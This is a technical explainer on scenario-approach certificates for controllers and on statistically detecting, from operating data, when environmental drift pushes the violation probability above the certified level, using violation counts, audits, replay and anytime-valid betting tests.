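# Detecting when environmental drift invalidates a deployed scenario certificate

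## What a scenario certificate promises and how drift breaks it

A scenario certificate is a probabilistic guarantee that an engineer computes for a design, typically a controller, from a finite sample of disturbances. A disturbance is anything the environment does to the system that the engineer cannot choose, such as wind on an aircraft or demand on a power network. The certificate guarantees, with confidence 1 − β, that the probability of a new disturbance making the design break its constraint is at most ε, where ε and β are both small.

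Engineers settle for this because a design that withstands every possible disturbance must satisfy infinitely many constraints at once, and such problems are often computationally intractable. Sampling makes them solvable, but the guarantee then holds only while disturbances keep coming from the distribution that the engineer sampled. When the environment changes, the certificate can become false even though none of its figures change. Detecting this from operating data is a problem of sequential statistics, and the first step is to state exactly what the certificate guarantees.

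### The scenario program

Calafiore and Campi introduced the scenario approach in two papers of 2005 and 2006, and *The scenario approach for systems and control design* (Campi, Garatti and Prandini, 2009) is a tutorial account. The engineer draws N disturbances, called scenarios, independently from a probability distribution P. The engineer then solves an ordinary optimisation problem to find the design x that minimises the objective while satisfying the constraint under all N scenarios. A design is a list of d adjustable numbers. The problem has to be convex in x, which means roughly that any blend of two acceptable designs is also acceptable. The engineer must be able to sample from P but doesn't need to know it.

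One of the tutorial's examples is a feedback controller whose actuator has a limited range. Each scenario is a complete disturbance signal over a run of many time steps. The program sets the coefficients of a filter inside the controller and a ceiling on the output energy, making that ceiling as low as possible. A run violates the constraint if the output energy exceeds the ceiling or the actuator passes its limit. In predictive control, which plans over a moving horizon, each scenario is similarly a disturbance trajectory over that horizon, as *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) describes.

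The violation probability V is the probability that a new disturbance makes the design break its constraint. Before sampling, V is random because the design depends on which scenarios are drawn. Once the design exists, V is fixed under P but unknown. The engineer cannot estimate it by counting violations among the scenarios, because the design satisfies all of them by construction.

### The guarantee and the running example

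Campi and Garatti (2008), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved that for every convex scenario program with a unique solution

Prob(V > ε) ≤ Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, with the sum running over i = 0, 1, …, d − 1.

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. The right-hand side is a binomial tail: the chance that a coin with probability ε of heads shows fewer than d heads in N tosses. The engineer fixes ε and β and then takes N large enough to push this tail below β. A simpler condition, which the 2009 tutorial gives alongside the exact one, is sufficient and needs no numerical search:

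N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d).

The running example is a controller like the one in the tutorial, with d = 10 (nine filter coefficients and the ceiling), ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁶. The simple condition gives 40 × (13.82 + 10) = 952.6, so the engineer samples N = 953 scenarios. Under the exact tail, 643 would have been enough. *On Repetitive Scenario Design* (Calafiore, 2016) states a slightly sharper simple condition with d − 1 in place of d, which gives 913. The extra scenarios reduce the exact tail to about 4 × 10⁻¹² at N = 953, far below the β on the certificate.

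The parameters differ greatly in how much they affect the number of scenarios required. Lowering β from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² raises the number given by the simple condition only from 953 to 1,506, because β sits inside a logarithm. Calafiore notes that values as low as 10⁻¹² are common, so that the certificate holds with "practical certainty". Halving ε doubles the number of scenarios. The number also depends on the dimension d because the engineer chooses the design after seeing the sample. For a single design fixed in advance, 270 scenarios without a violation would be enough for ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁶, since 0.95²⁷⁰ is just under 10⁻⁶. An optimiser with ten numbers to adjust can fit the design to the particular scenarios in the sample, and the extra scenarios compensate for this.

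Each run of the deployed controller is an episode, which yields one observation of whether the constraint was met or violated. The system runs 100 episodes a day.

| Quantity | Value in the running example |
|---|---|
| Design parameters, d | 10 |
| Certified level, ε | 0.05 (5 violations a day on average) |
| Confidence parameter, β | 10⁻⁶ |
| Scenarios, N | 953 |
| Episodes | 100 a day |
| V before drift | 0.01 (1 violation a day on average) |
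| V after drift | 0.10 (10 violations a day on average) |

The certificate allows V to be as high as 0.05, but the distribution of V explains why it should start near 0.01. A scenario is a support constraint if removing it changes the solution, and a convex program with d adjustable numbers has at most d support constraints. Campi and Garatti call a problem fully supported if it has exactly d with probability one, and for such problems their bound is an equality. The density of V is then proportional to vᵈ⁻¹(1 − v)ᴺ⁻ᵈ, a Beta distribution with parameters d and N − d + 1 (Berger and Jungers, 2025, *Online Complexity Estimation for Repetitive Scenario Design*). In the running example this is Beta(10, 944), which has a mean of 10/954, or about 0.0105, and a standard deviation of about 0.003. Fewer than one design in a hundred would start with V above 0.02.

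So the true risk V usually starts at about a fifth of the certified level ε, because ε has to bound the risk for all but a millionth of the possible draws. For problems that are not fully supported, the Beta distribution is only a bound, and V tends to be lower still. Berger and Jungers note that the bound can be quite conservative when there are few support constraints relative to d. The gap between V and ε matters a great deal in monitoring, since the certificate becomes false only when drift raises V above ε.

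### Where the proof needs an unchanged distribution

The theorem holds for any distribution P of the uncertainty, which Calafiore calls a remarkable feature, but the scenarios must be drawn from the same P that defines V. Campi and Garatti's proof for fully supported problems shows where this condition is needed.

We can group all possible samples of N scenarios by which d of them are the support constraints. One group contains the samples in which these are the first d. Solving the program with the first d scenarios alone gives a solution with some violation probability α. A sample belongs to this group exactly when none of its other N − d scenarios violates that solution. Each of the others avoids a violation with probability 1 − α, and since they are independent, all of them do so with probability (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵈ. A design with a large α is therefore unlikely to be the final solution.

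For every sample size N ≥ d, some set of d scenarios must be the support set, so the probabilities of all the possible sets add up to one. Only one distribution of α satisfies this condition for every N, namely Prob(α ≤ a) = aᵈ. Multiplying its density by C(N, d)(1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵈ gives the Beta density, and integrating that from ε to 1 gives the binomial tail.

The number α determines how likely the design is to satisfy the other scenarios, and it is also the risk of a violation in operation if the operating environment follows P. If the environment follows a different distribution Q, that risk is the probability of a violation under Q, which the proof does not relate to α. The 953 scenarios tested the design against P, so they contain no information about Q without an assumption about how far apart P and Q are.

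Newer versions of the theory have the same dependence. *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties* (Carè, Campi and Garatti, 2026) uses a bound that the engineer calculates after solving the problem, from the smallest number of scenarios that reproduces the solution. This bound can certify the design without a separate test set, but it still applies only to the risk under the distribution that produced the data. The same condition applies to learned barrier certificates, which are functions that separate safe states from unsafe ones. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes its method as valid for any state distribution "provided that the training samples are drawn from the same distribution".

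A scenario certificate does not change when the environment drifts, as a geometric example from Campi and Garatti helps illustrate. They sample 1,650 points in the plane from an unknown density and compute the strip of smallest vertical width that contains them all. With confidence of about 1 − 10⁻⁵, the strip holds at least 99% of the probability. Suppose the source of the points then moves upwards by twice the strip's width. Every new point that would have fallen inside the strip now lands outside it. Yet the certificate depends only on the sample size, the number of adjustable parameters (three) and the chosen ε, none of which has changed. The same is true of a controller's certificate, so drift can be detected only from new observations.

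The mismatch can also exist on the first day. Scenario methods typically need independent, identically distributed data, so each sample should come from a separate run of the system. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, point out that collecting such data is slow, costly and disruptive, so these methods mainly suit settings with a simulator. If a simulator supplies the scenarios, P is the simulator's distribution. Any difference between the simulator and the field then acts like drift at the moment of deployment, and β does not account for it.

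### Drift, invalidation and bad luck

Drift is any change in the distribution of disturbances after the engineer sampled the scenarios. It doesn't always make the certificate false, because V measures only the probability of disturbances for which the design fails, and a distribution can change a good deal without increasing that probability. If the points in the strip example move closer to the middle line, more of the distribution lies inside the strip and V falls. In the running example, drift might raise V from 0.01 to 0.03. The controller would then fail three times as often, which its operator may well want to know, but the certificate would still be true because V is below its limit of 0.05.

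The certificate becomes invalid when V rises above ε. In the main version of the running example, drift raises V from 0.01 to 0.10. Violations increase from about one a day to about ten, while the certificate allows five a day on average. A monitor that detects any change in the disturbances and a monitor that detects V above 0.05 would both raise an alarm in this case. If V rose only to 0.03, the first would raise an alarm and the second would not, and both would be working correctly.

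The certificate can also be false from the start, without any drift, if the drawn scenarios happen to be unrepresentative. Campi and colleagues mention the extreme case of drawing the same constraint N times. A design based on an unrepresentative draw can generalise so badly that V exceeds ε under the original P, but the probability of this is at most β, one in a million here. Violation counts alone cannot distinguish such a draw from drift that occurred before monitoring began, because V is too high in both cases. But the bad draw is far less likely a priori, so an operator who becomes convinced that V is above 0.05 should first suspect a changed environment or scenarios that never matched the field.

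### Sudden and gradual drift

Drift can happen in one step. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) models this with a piecewise-stationary sequence of distributions, in which the distribution stays fixed within each segment and changes at the start of the next. In the running example, V is 0.01 up to some episode and 0.10 from the next episode on, so the certificate becomes invalid as soon as the distribution changes.

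Under gradual drift, violations can increase while the certificate is still true. Suppose V climbs by 0.01 a day, reaching 0.05 after four days and 0.10 after nine. During the first four days the system produces about 12 violations, compared with about 4 in an unchanged environment, yet the certificate remains true throughout. *Don't Look Back in Anger* (2025), a paper on decisions from nonstationary data, lets the distribution vary over time but assumes that the next one is not too far from the past ones. Old data remain partly useful under this kind of assumption, but may be useless after a large sudden jump. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024), a survey of a related statistical method, treats a single shift between calibration and deployment, such as a change in traffic or weather, separately from a distribution that may change at every time step.

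The cause of the drift also matters. *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift* (2021) distinguishes feedback, in which decisions change the distribution, from slow change over time that is unrelated to those decisions. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) brings feedback into the scenario program by letting the disturbance distribution depend on the deployed design. For example, other drivers may behave differently around an automated car once it has a new controller. Scenarios recorded under the old controller then no longer describe the environment in which the new one operates, and waiting does not bring the old distribution back.

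### Stopping rules, false alarms and delay

Monitoring a certificate requires a stopping rule, fixed in advance, that specifies when the data so far justify an alarm. A false alarm is one raised when the condition the monitor is meant to detect does not hold. If the environment has drifted and V = 0.03, an alarm is correct for a monitor meant to detect change but false for one meant to detect invalidation. Detection delay is the time from the change to the alarm. With gradual drift, one has to specify whether the delay is measured from when the distribution begins to move or from when V crosses ε. In the example above, these are four days apart.

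Suppose the operator uses a crude rule, counting the violations at the end of each day and raising an alarm if there are ten or more. This rule shows how these quantities trade off. If V suddenly rises to 0.10 at the start of a day, each day's count reaches ten with probability 0.55, so the average delay is a little under two days. If V is exactly the certified 0.05, the count reaches ten with probability 0.028, which means a false alarm about every 35 days. At the usual starting value of 0.01, false alarms would occur less than once in ten million days. The false alarm rate therefore depends heavily on how far V is below ε, which the operator does not know.

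## Choosing what to record during operation

The crude rule of counting violations at the end of each day works only if the operator can see them. But the operator may discover a violation only during an inspection, or a fallback controller may intervene before one occurs. The operator can also record other signals, such as how close each run came to the limit or the wind conditions. These are often available sooner than violations, but most are only loosely related to the violation probability V.

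### Four signals and their relation to V

The yes-or-no record of whether a run broke the certified constraint has expected value V by definition, so it estimates V directly, without a model of the system. But it is slow to reveal drift. It doesn't distinguish a run that stayed just inside the limit from one that was never in danger, and at V = 0.01 it shows only one violation a day.

The margin is the distance by which a run stayed inside the limit. The controller in the running example has limits on output energy and on the actuator, so its margin is the smaller of the two distances, each expressed as a share of its limit. Because every run yields a margin, a decline can show up before violations increase. For automated cars, *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) uses the smallest time-to-collision in a simulated run. A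 value of zero is a crash, and values up to 0.5 count as near-crashes.

V is the probability that the margin is negative, so it depends on the tail of the margin's distribution, not on the average. V can fall even as the average margin shrinks, if the spread also narrows. The operator also has to measure the margin, because a margin predicted by a fast model includes the model's errors. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) tested a fast linear approximation that predicts whether losing one power line would overload another. In a stressed network, 33.5% of the outages that the approximation rated safe caused an overload. With a 10% safety buffer, the figure was 33.6%.

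Disturbance statistics, such as the mean and variance of the wind, are available at every time step, whichever controller is running. But drift does not always raise V, and the size of a change in the disturbances is a poor guide to its effect. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, shows this with an income-prediction task. The inputs in Washington, DC and in South Dakota differ from those in California by similar amounts, but the error rate is 17.1% in California, 14.9% in DC and 27.8% in South Dakota. People also can't reliably judge by eye which shifts matter. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, corrupted images of handwritten digits in several ways. Shifting the digit's position, arguably the least harmful change to a human viewer, harmed the classifier's performance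 the most.

The last signal requires a barrier function V, which assigns a number to each state of the system. V is at least 1 outside the safe set, and its expected value must not increase from one step to the next. The starting value of V then bounds the probability of ever leaving the safe set. Each time step provides a new observation, but Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* that a single increase may be chance, so a monitor has to accumulate evidence over many steps. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* that an alarm is evidence against the barrier condition and doesn't directly predict that the system will become unsafe. The condition is sufficient for safety but not necessary, so it can fail while V remains low.

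| Signal | What it shows | How soon | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | Whether V exceeds ε | Slowly; one yes or no per run | The true outcome of each run |
| Margin | Whether runs are getting closer to the limit | Often before violations increase | A measured margin, and a tail model to infer V |
| Disturbance statistics | Whether the environment has changed | Soonest; data at every time step | Sensors, and a reference sample |
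| Barrier increments | Whether the barrier condition still holds | Within a run | A barrier function and a measured state |

The operator should therefore use the violation record to judge whether the certificate is still true. The other signals are more useful as early warnings, but the operator should still store the raw disturbances of every run, not just summary statistics, because the raw data make it possible to reconstruct outcomes that nobody observed.

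### What counts as one observation

We can learn about V from an observation only if it records the same kind of event that defines V. In the running example, each scenario covers a whole run, so each run gives one yes-or-no observation, however many time steps it contains. The same holds when the requirement is more complex than a limit on some quantity. For example, *Maximally Resilient Controllers under Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) requires the whole trajectory to satisfy a temporal-logic formula, a formal statement about what must happen and in what order.

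Counting violating time steps instead of violating runs can hide an invalid certificate. Suppose each run has 200 steps and a violating run exceeds the actuator limit in four of them. If V = 0.10, twice the certified 0.05, the share of steps in violation is 0.10 × 4/200 = 0.002, which looks 25 times better than the certified value. A count of time steps also misses violations of the output energy limit, because that limit applies to the total over the run.

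Episodes should also begin and end as the scenarios did. If the scenarios assumed that the system starts from rest, a run that begins while the system is still recovering from the previous one tests a different constraint. Overlapping episodes are also a problem, because a single gust can appear in 200 observations if the operator evaluates a 200-step window and moves it forward one step at a time.

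For some certificates, the time step is the right unit. Schildbach, Fagiano and colleagues (2013), in *The Scenario Approach for Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, design a controller that draws new scenarios and plans again at every step, and they bound the average share of steps in violation. In their example, 19 scenarios per step are enough to keep the expected share at or below 2/(19 + 1) = 0.10, and a simulation of 10,000 steps had violations in 9.87% of them. Earlier methods, which aimed to meet the limit at each individual step with high confidence, needed about 400 scenarios and produced violations in about 0.05% of steps. The probability of a violation at the next step depends on the current state and the scenarios just drawn, but its average over the new scenarios stays within the bound from every state, so a monitor can count steps.

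### When a fallback hides the violation

Many systems have a fallback controller or human supervisor that takes over when a run is going badly. If the certificate covers the controller and the fallback together, the operator can simply record how each run ended. If it covers the controller alone, a takeover censors the observation, because nobody sees whether the controller would have violated its constraint.

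Suppose V has risen to 0.10, so that 10 of the day's 100 runs would end in a violation without the fallback. The fallback takes over in 12 runs, including 8 of those 10, so the log contains two violations. If the operator discards the runs with a takeover, the violation rate appears to be 2/88, or 0.023, and the invalid certificate looks valid. Counting every takeover as a violation gives 0.14, which overestimates V. That is the safer error, but it can cause false alarms. Before the drift, when V was 0.01, a cautious fallback might have taken over in six runs a day, including the one that would have failed. The operator would then have recorded a rate of 0.06, which is above the certified level.

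Hospitals have the same problem. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) considers algorithms that predict a patient's risk under standard care. Clinicians give extra treatment to patients with high predicted risk, which changes the outcome the algorithm was predicting. The remaining patients are mostly low-risk, so the algorithm's overall error rate on them is misleading. Feng and colleagues show that monitoring only these patients can still be valid if it tracks the outcome rate at each level of predicted risk and one of two conditions holds. Either the decision to treat patients with the same predicted risk is unrelated to the outcome they would have had under standard care, or the bias from losing the treated patients stays constant over time.

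Neither condition is fully satisfactory for a certificate. The condition on treatment decisions fails if a supervisor reacts to something that is not in the log. A constant bias cancels out when the operator compares two periods, so the operator can still detect a change. However, the certificate limits the level of V, which remains unknown.

Censoring can also slow detection even when it causes no false alarms. In one set of simulations, Feng and colleagues assumed that clinicians treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. Detection took substantially longer when the drift mainly affected high-risk patients, because few of them were left in the data. A fallback that always takes over in the hardest runs slows detection of drift in those runs for the same reason. One remedy Feng and colleagues mention is to withhold the algorithm's recommendation from randomly chosen patients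 where this is ethical. The equivalent for a controller is to switch the fallback off in a random sample of runs, which is only acceptable when a violation does little harm.

### Replaying the disturbance

Replay can recover the missing outcome without letting the failure happen. The operator measures the disturbance throughout the run, including the part after the takeover, and then simulates the certified controller against it. Xu (2026), in *Online Control via Counterfactual Tracking*, uses the same idea to compare control policies on a linear system

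xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + wₜ,

where x is the state, u the control input and w the disturbance. If the engineer knows A and B and can measure the state, then wₜ = xₜ₊₁ − Axₜ − Buₜ. The simulation starts from the run's actual initial state and applies the certified controller to w₀, w₁ and so on. The operator then checks the constraint on the simulated trajectory and records a yes or no as for any other run.

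*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers about 6.1 million miles in which a trained operator could take over from the automated driver, as well as 65,000 driverless miles. More than 99.9% of the simulations of what would have happened without a takeover showed no contact. The rest produced 29 simulated contacts that would be missing from a record of only the 18 that actually occurred. The simulations used the software version that was on the car at the time, which is essential for a certificate because V refers to one fixed design.

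Replay assumes that the disturbance would have been the same whichever controller was acting. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) formally assumes that external variables capture all the randomness, so the current state, the action and these variables exactly determine the next state. This assumption suits wind on an aircraft but not other drivers on a road. Schwall and colleagues describe a car that begins to slow for a pedestrian before its operator takes over and resumes speed. In the replay the car keeps slowing, and the vehicle behind appears to drive into it because it had no reason to brake in the original recording. Waymo therefore adds a model of how people avoid collisions, so the replayed outcome also depends on that model.

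Recovering the disturbance also requires a correct dynamics model. If the true matrices are A + ΔA and B + ΔB, the recovered disturbance is wₜ + ΔAxₜ + ΔBuₜ. The error depends on the states and inputs of the original run, which differ from those the certified controller would have produced. Learning the dynamics from data does not remove the problem. *Look Back* (2026) trains control policies on replayed experience with a learned model, and its learning signal is unbiased only as long as the model is exact.

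Replaying runs that used only the certified controller can't expose an error in A or B, because the recovered disturbances reproduce the recorded trajectory exactly, whatever matrices the engineer assumed. A separate wind sensor would provide a real test of these matrices. So would switching controllers at scheduled times, because the recovered disturbances should not change when the controller does.

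The replayed controller must also receive only the information it would have had at each moment. *Look Back* notes that an earlier method gave its planner the future inputs, which biased its estimates towards foresight. Replay needs a disturbance record for the whole episode. If the fallback ends the run early, the rest of the disturbance is missing and the outcome may remain unknown.

### Late outcomes and random audits

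Some outcomes arrive late or are expensive to obtain. If every result takes three days, the monitor raises its alarms three days later but is otherwise unaffected. Podkopaev and Ramdas design their tests to accept outcomes that arrive late or in batches. A delay that depends on the outcome, however, biases the latest records. If staff report failures on the same day but confirm successes only after an inspection, those records will contain too many violations. The operator should therefore wait for a whole batch of results before using any of them. When true outcomes arrive only every k steps, a monitor can also use predicted outcomes in between, as in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026). The larger k is, the more the result depends on the predictions.

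If checking every run is impractical, the operator can audit a random sample, chosen without regard to the runs' outcomes. After the drift in the running example, auditing 10% of runs would find about one violation per day instead of ten. The operator can audit some runs more often than others, such as those in high winds, as long as the probability of auditing each run is known. A violation found in a run that had a 0.1 chance of being audited then counts as ten, which makes the weighted count correct on average. *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (2024) proves that a sequential test remains valid with this kind of weighting. The method keeps the audit probability above a fixed minimum so that no single run receives an enormous weight.

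It seems natural to audit rarely in quiet periods and intensively after a bad result. Cao shows what this costs. For any rule that chooses audits only from past audit results, the worst-case detection delay is, to leading order, at least

(log A)/h + 1/b.

Here b is the share of runs audited in normal operation, A is larger when the operator tolerates fewer false alarms, and h measures how far the new risk is above the limit. The term 1/b is the wait for the next audit after the change, which is 10 runs if b is 10% and 100 runs, or a full day, if b is 1%. If the harmful change also alters the disturbances, disturbance statistics can remove this wait by triggering intensive auditing. The alarm still depends only on audited outcomes, so a harmless shift doesn't invalidate it. But such a shift can lead the operator to audit almost every run.

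Audits are especially valuable when the controller itself changes the conditions in which it operates. Manoharan replaced a simple rule for dispatching power with one that minimised cost, and the share of line outages that would cause an overload rose from 0.30 to 0.61. The aim was to skip the full calculation for outages that seemed safe while keeping the overload rate among the skipped outages below 0.15. A threshold calibrated under the old rule missed this target, with a rate of 0.166. New random audits in each control period kept the rate at 0.043 because they sampled the conditions the new controller created. The audits required the full calculation for 84% of outages, compared with 54% for the old threshold.

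Such an audit needs at least 45 cases to certify a violation rate of at most 0.05 with 90% confidence, even if none of them is a violation. At ten audits a day, that takes four and a half days. The same formula gave 270 scenarios for a fixed design at a confidence parameter of one in a million.

### Dependence between episodes

Even a complete and accurate violation record can mislead if violations cluster. Suppose a tenth of days are stormy, with a violation probability of 0.30 per run, and the rest are calm, with a probability of 0.005. The overall risk is 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.005 = 0.0345. If the engineer sampled scenarios from the whole mix of weather, the certificate is true. But a stormy day with 100 runs produces about 30 violations, so the crude rule of ten or more violations a day will almost certainly raise an alarm. This happens about every ten days. If runs were independent with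 the same overall risk, it would happen about once in 400 days.

The certificate limits the average risk over the distribution of disturbances, but many sequential tests assume that the risk is at most 0.05 in every episode, given what has happened so far. That assumption is false on a stormy day. Dependence between observations also makes ordinary error formulas unreliable. *Drift-Aware Spectral Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Streaming Data* (2026) reports a simulation with 360 observations, which were independent only if they were more than ten places apart. The average missed its true value by 0.10 with probability 0.068, whereas the formula for independent data gives 0.0015.

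One response is to test the average risk so far, as Podkopaev and Ramdas do for environments that change over time. Their method allows the risk to differ between observations but requires the observations to be independent, which is reasonable here if the runs are independent given the weather. A storm raises the average less as calm days accumulate, but an early storm can still cause an alarm. If the first day is stormy, the average risk stays above 0.05 until the seventh day. A long quiet history also delays the detection of real drift. If V is 0.01 for 100 days and then jumps to 0.10, the average takes another 80 days to reach 0.05.

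Thinning means keeping only every K-th observation, with K large enough for the retained ones to be almost independent. If each day's weather is independent of the last, the operator could keep one run a day. Each retained run would have a risk of 0.0345 given the past, and a test against 0.05 would be valid. But this would discard 99% of the data, so after a rise in V to 0.10, the thinned record would contain one violation every ten days instead of ten a day.

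Grouping the runs into blocks avoids throwing them away. The operator treats each day's violation rate as one observation, which is less noisy than a single run. The variance of the daily rate in the storm example is about 0.0081, compared with 0.033 for a single run, so a day of 100 runs is worth about four independent runs. If storms last longer than a day, the blocks need to be longer or have gaps between them. *Conformal Predictions under Markovian Data* (2024) describes the standard construction, which divides the data into alternating blocks and uses every second one as a gap between the others. The argument applies to stationary data, so the mix of weather must not be changing.

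Conditioning on weather keeps all the data and can detect drift fastest. The operator records stormy and calm runs separately and compares each group with its own expected rate. A rise from 0.005 to 0.05 on calm days then stands out immediately because storms don't obscure it. But the certificate sets no separate limits for stormy and calm weather, so the engineer has to estimate them from simulations or earlier operation. Storm data also accumulate slowly, at an average of ten runs a day. The operator also has to monitor how often storms occur. If their share of days rises from 10% to 20%, V becomes 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.005 = 0.064, and the certificate is invalid even though the risk in each kind of weather is unchanged.

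## Testing whether violations exceed the certified level

An operator checks the violation record every day for months or years and acts the first time it looks bad, so each check is another chance for a false alarm. A textbook test doesn't account for these repeated checks, because it fixes the number of episodes in advance and tests only once whether the violation count is too high for a rate of 0.05.

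### Why a daily test raises too many false alarms

Suppose V is exactly 0.05. A day of 100 episodes then has 12 or more violations with probability 0.0043, so raising an alarm at 12 or more is a valid test at the 1% level on any single day. But applied daily, this test raises at least one false alarm with probability 0.12 over 30 days and 0.79 over a year.

Pooling all the data since deployment slows the accumulation of false alarms, because consecutive results share most of their data, but does not stop it. Suppose the operator computes the overall violation rate every evening and raises an alarm if it is significantly above 0.05 at the 1% level, using the usual normal approximation. The probability of a false alarm is about 7% within 30 days and 13% within a year, and with unlimited time a false alarm is certain. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and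 Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, trace warnings about this practice back to the 1940s and quote an early name for it, "sampling to a foregone conclusion".

Podkopaev and Ramdas demonstrated the effect with simulated yes-or-no data whose true mean was 0.6. They computed a standard lower confidence bound with a nominal error rate of 10%. The error rate was correct when they computed the bound once, at a sample size fixed in advance. When they recomputed the bound as data arrived, up to 1,000 observations, the probability of at least one error quickly rose above 10%.

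One fix is to divide the permitted error α among the looks. For example, the i-th look can get 6α/(π²i²), because these shares add up to α. With α = 0.01 and one look a day, the test on day 30 would have to reach a significance level of about 7 × 10⁻⁶. This is valid but stricter than necessary, because it doesn't account for how much the successive tests overlap.

The closest precedent for testing a certificate against operating data is the fixed-sample test in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021). They train a robot policy with a PAC-Bayes bound, which limits the policy's expected cost with a stated confidence over the sampled training environments. If n trials in new environments have an average cost C above the bound B, the p-value is at most exp(−2n(C − B)²). They trained a robot arm on 500 simulated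 mugs, with a bound of 0.1 on the probability of a failed grasp, and then gave it bowls. The test detected the change after four attempts in simulation and three on a real arm. By the formula, at least three of the four simulated grasps and all three real ones must have failed.

The test also rarely raised an alarm over harmless changes. When a drone flew through obstacle courses that were different but no harder, the test did so for 0.1% of the sets of trials. Two standard detectors of unfamiliar inputs raised alarms for 100% and 98.6% of the sets.

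The method is less suited to a small certified level. In the running example, an observed violation rate of 0.10 would take 921 episodes to give a p-value of 0.01. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for a variance of 0.25, the largest possible for a cost between 0 and 1, but a yes-or-no record with a rate of 0.05 has a variance of only 0.0475. The guarantee also holds only for a number of trials fixed in advance, and Farid and colleagues leave the case where environments arrive one at a time to future work.

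### Betting against the certificate

An anytime-valid test keeps its error guarantee however often the operator looks. Its null hypothesis is that in every episode, given everything that has happened before, the probability of a violation is at most ε. To build the test, imagine a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on violations at odds that would be fair if the risk were exactly ε. Let Xₜ be 1 if episode t ends in a violation and 0 otherwise. The wealth after episode t is

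Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ × (1 + λₜ(Xₜ − ε)), with W₀ = 1.

The stake λₜ lies between 0 and 1/ε. The gambler can base it on all earlier episodes but must choose it before seeing the outcome of episode t. The operator raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 100 for α = 0.01. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses this test to monitor the errors of deployed machine-learning models.

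If the null hypothesis is true, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most α. The proof is short. Given the past, Xₜ has an expected value of at most ε, so the factor 1 + λₜ(Xₜ − ε) has an expected value of at most 1. No choice of stakes can therefore make the wealth grow on average. Now suppose the gambler stops as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α, or after n episodes if it never does. The expected final wealth is still at most 1. It is never negative, and it is at least 1/α whenever an alarm has occurred, so

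(1/α) × Prob(alarm within n episodes) ≤ 1.

Multiplying by α gives the bound, which holds for every n and therefore for unlimited operation. This is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. The wealth is an e-process, a running measure of evidence that starts at 1 and has an expected value of at most 1 at any stopping time when the null hypothesis is true.

The bound so far covers alarms raised while V is at most ε. An operator who treats an alarm as a sign of drift also needs to know how likely an alarm is when the environment has not changed. In that case, the probability that the certificate was false from the start is at most β, and if it was true, the probability of an alarm is at most α. The probability of either of two events is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so an alarm without drift has probability at most α + β, or 0.010001 in the running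 example.

Podkopaev and Ramdas add error probabilities in the same way, and typically split the total equally between the risk estimate made before deployment and the monitoring afterwards. When β is one in a million, almost all of the permitted error can go to monitoring.

### The test in the running example

If the operator wants to detect a rise in V to 0.10, the best stake is (0.10 − 0.05)/(0.05 × 0.95), or about 1.053. A violation then multiplies the wealth by 0.10/0.05 = 2, and a clean episode multiplies it by 0.90/0.95 ≈ 0.947, so about 13 clean episodes cancel out one violation.

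If V is 0.10 from the start, the logarithm of the wealth grows by an average of 0.10 × ln 2 + 0.90 × ln 0.947 = 0.0207 per episode. It must reach ln 100 = 4.605, which takes about 223 episodes, or just over two days. The true average is about a dozen episodes longer because the last violation usually carries the wealth past 100.

The test raises an alarm when the number of violations in n episodes exceeds about 6.2 + 0.072n. If V rises to 0.06, the certificate is false, but the test can miss this because violations are too rare for the wealth to grow with this stake.

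| V from the start | Episodes to alarm, stake aimed at 0.10 | Episodes to alarm, stake aimed at the true V |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | Usually no alarm | 4,640 |
| 0.08 | 810 | 570 |
| 0.10 | 223 | 223 |
| 0.15 | 79 | 66 |
| 0.20 | 48 | 33 |

Even with the ideal stake, detecting a risk of 0.06 takes more than six weeks. The stake chosen for 0.10 works well for larger increases, so an operator who is unsure how large the increase will be should choose the stake for the smallest increase that would matter in practice.

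### Choosing the stake

The ideal stake maximises the expected logarithm of the wealth. If V = 0.10, maximising the expected wealth instead would mean choosing the largest possible stake, λ = 20. At that stake, a violation multiplies the wealth by 20 and a clean episode reduces it to zero. The expected wealth doubles with every episode, but the gambler cannot recover from the first clean one. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm". They also note that when observations are independent with a fixed distribution, maximising the expected logarithm minimises the expected time to an alarm in the limit of small α.

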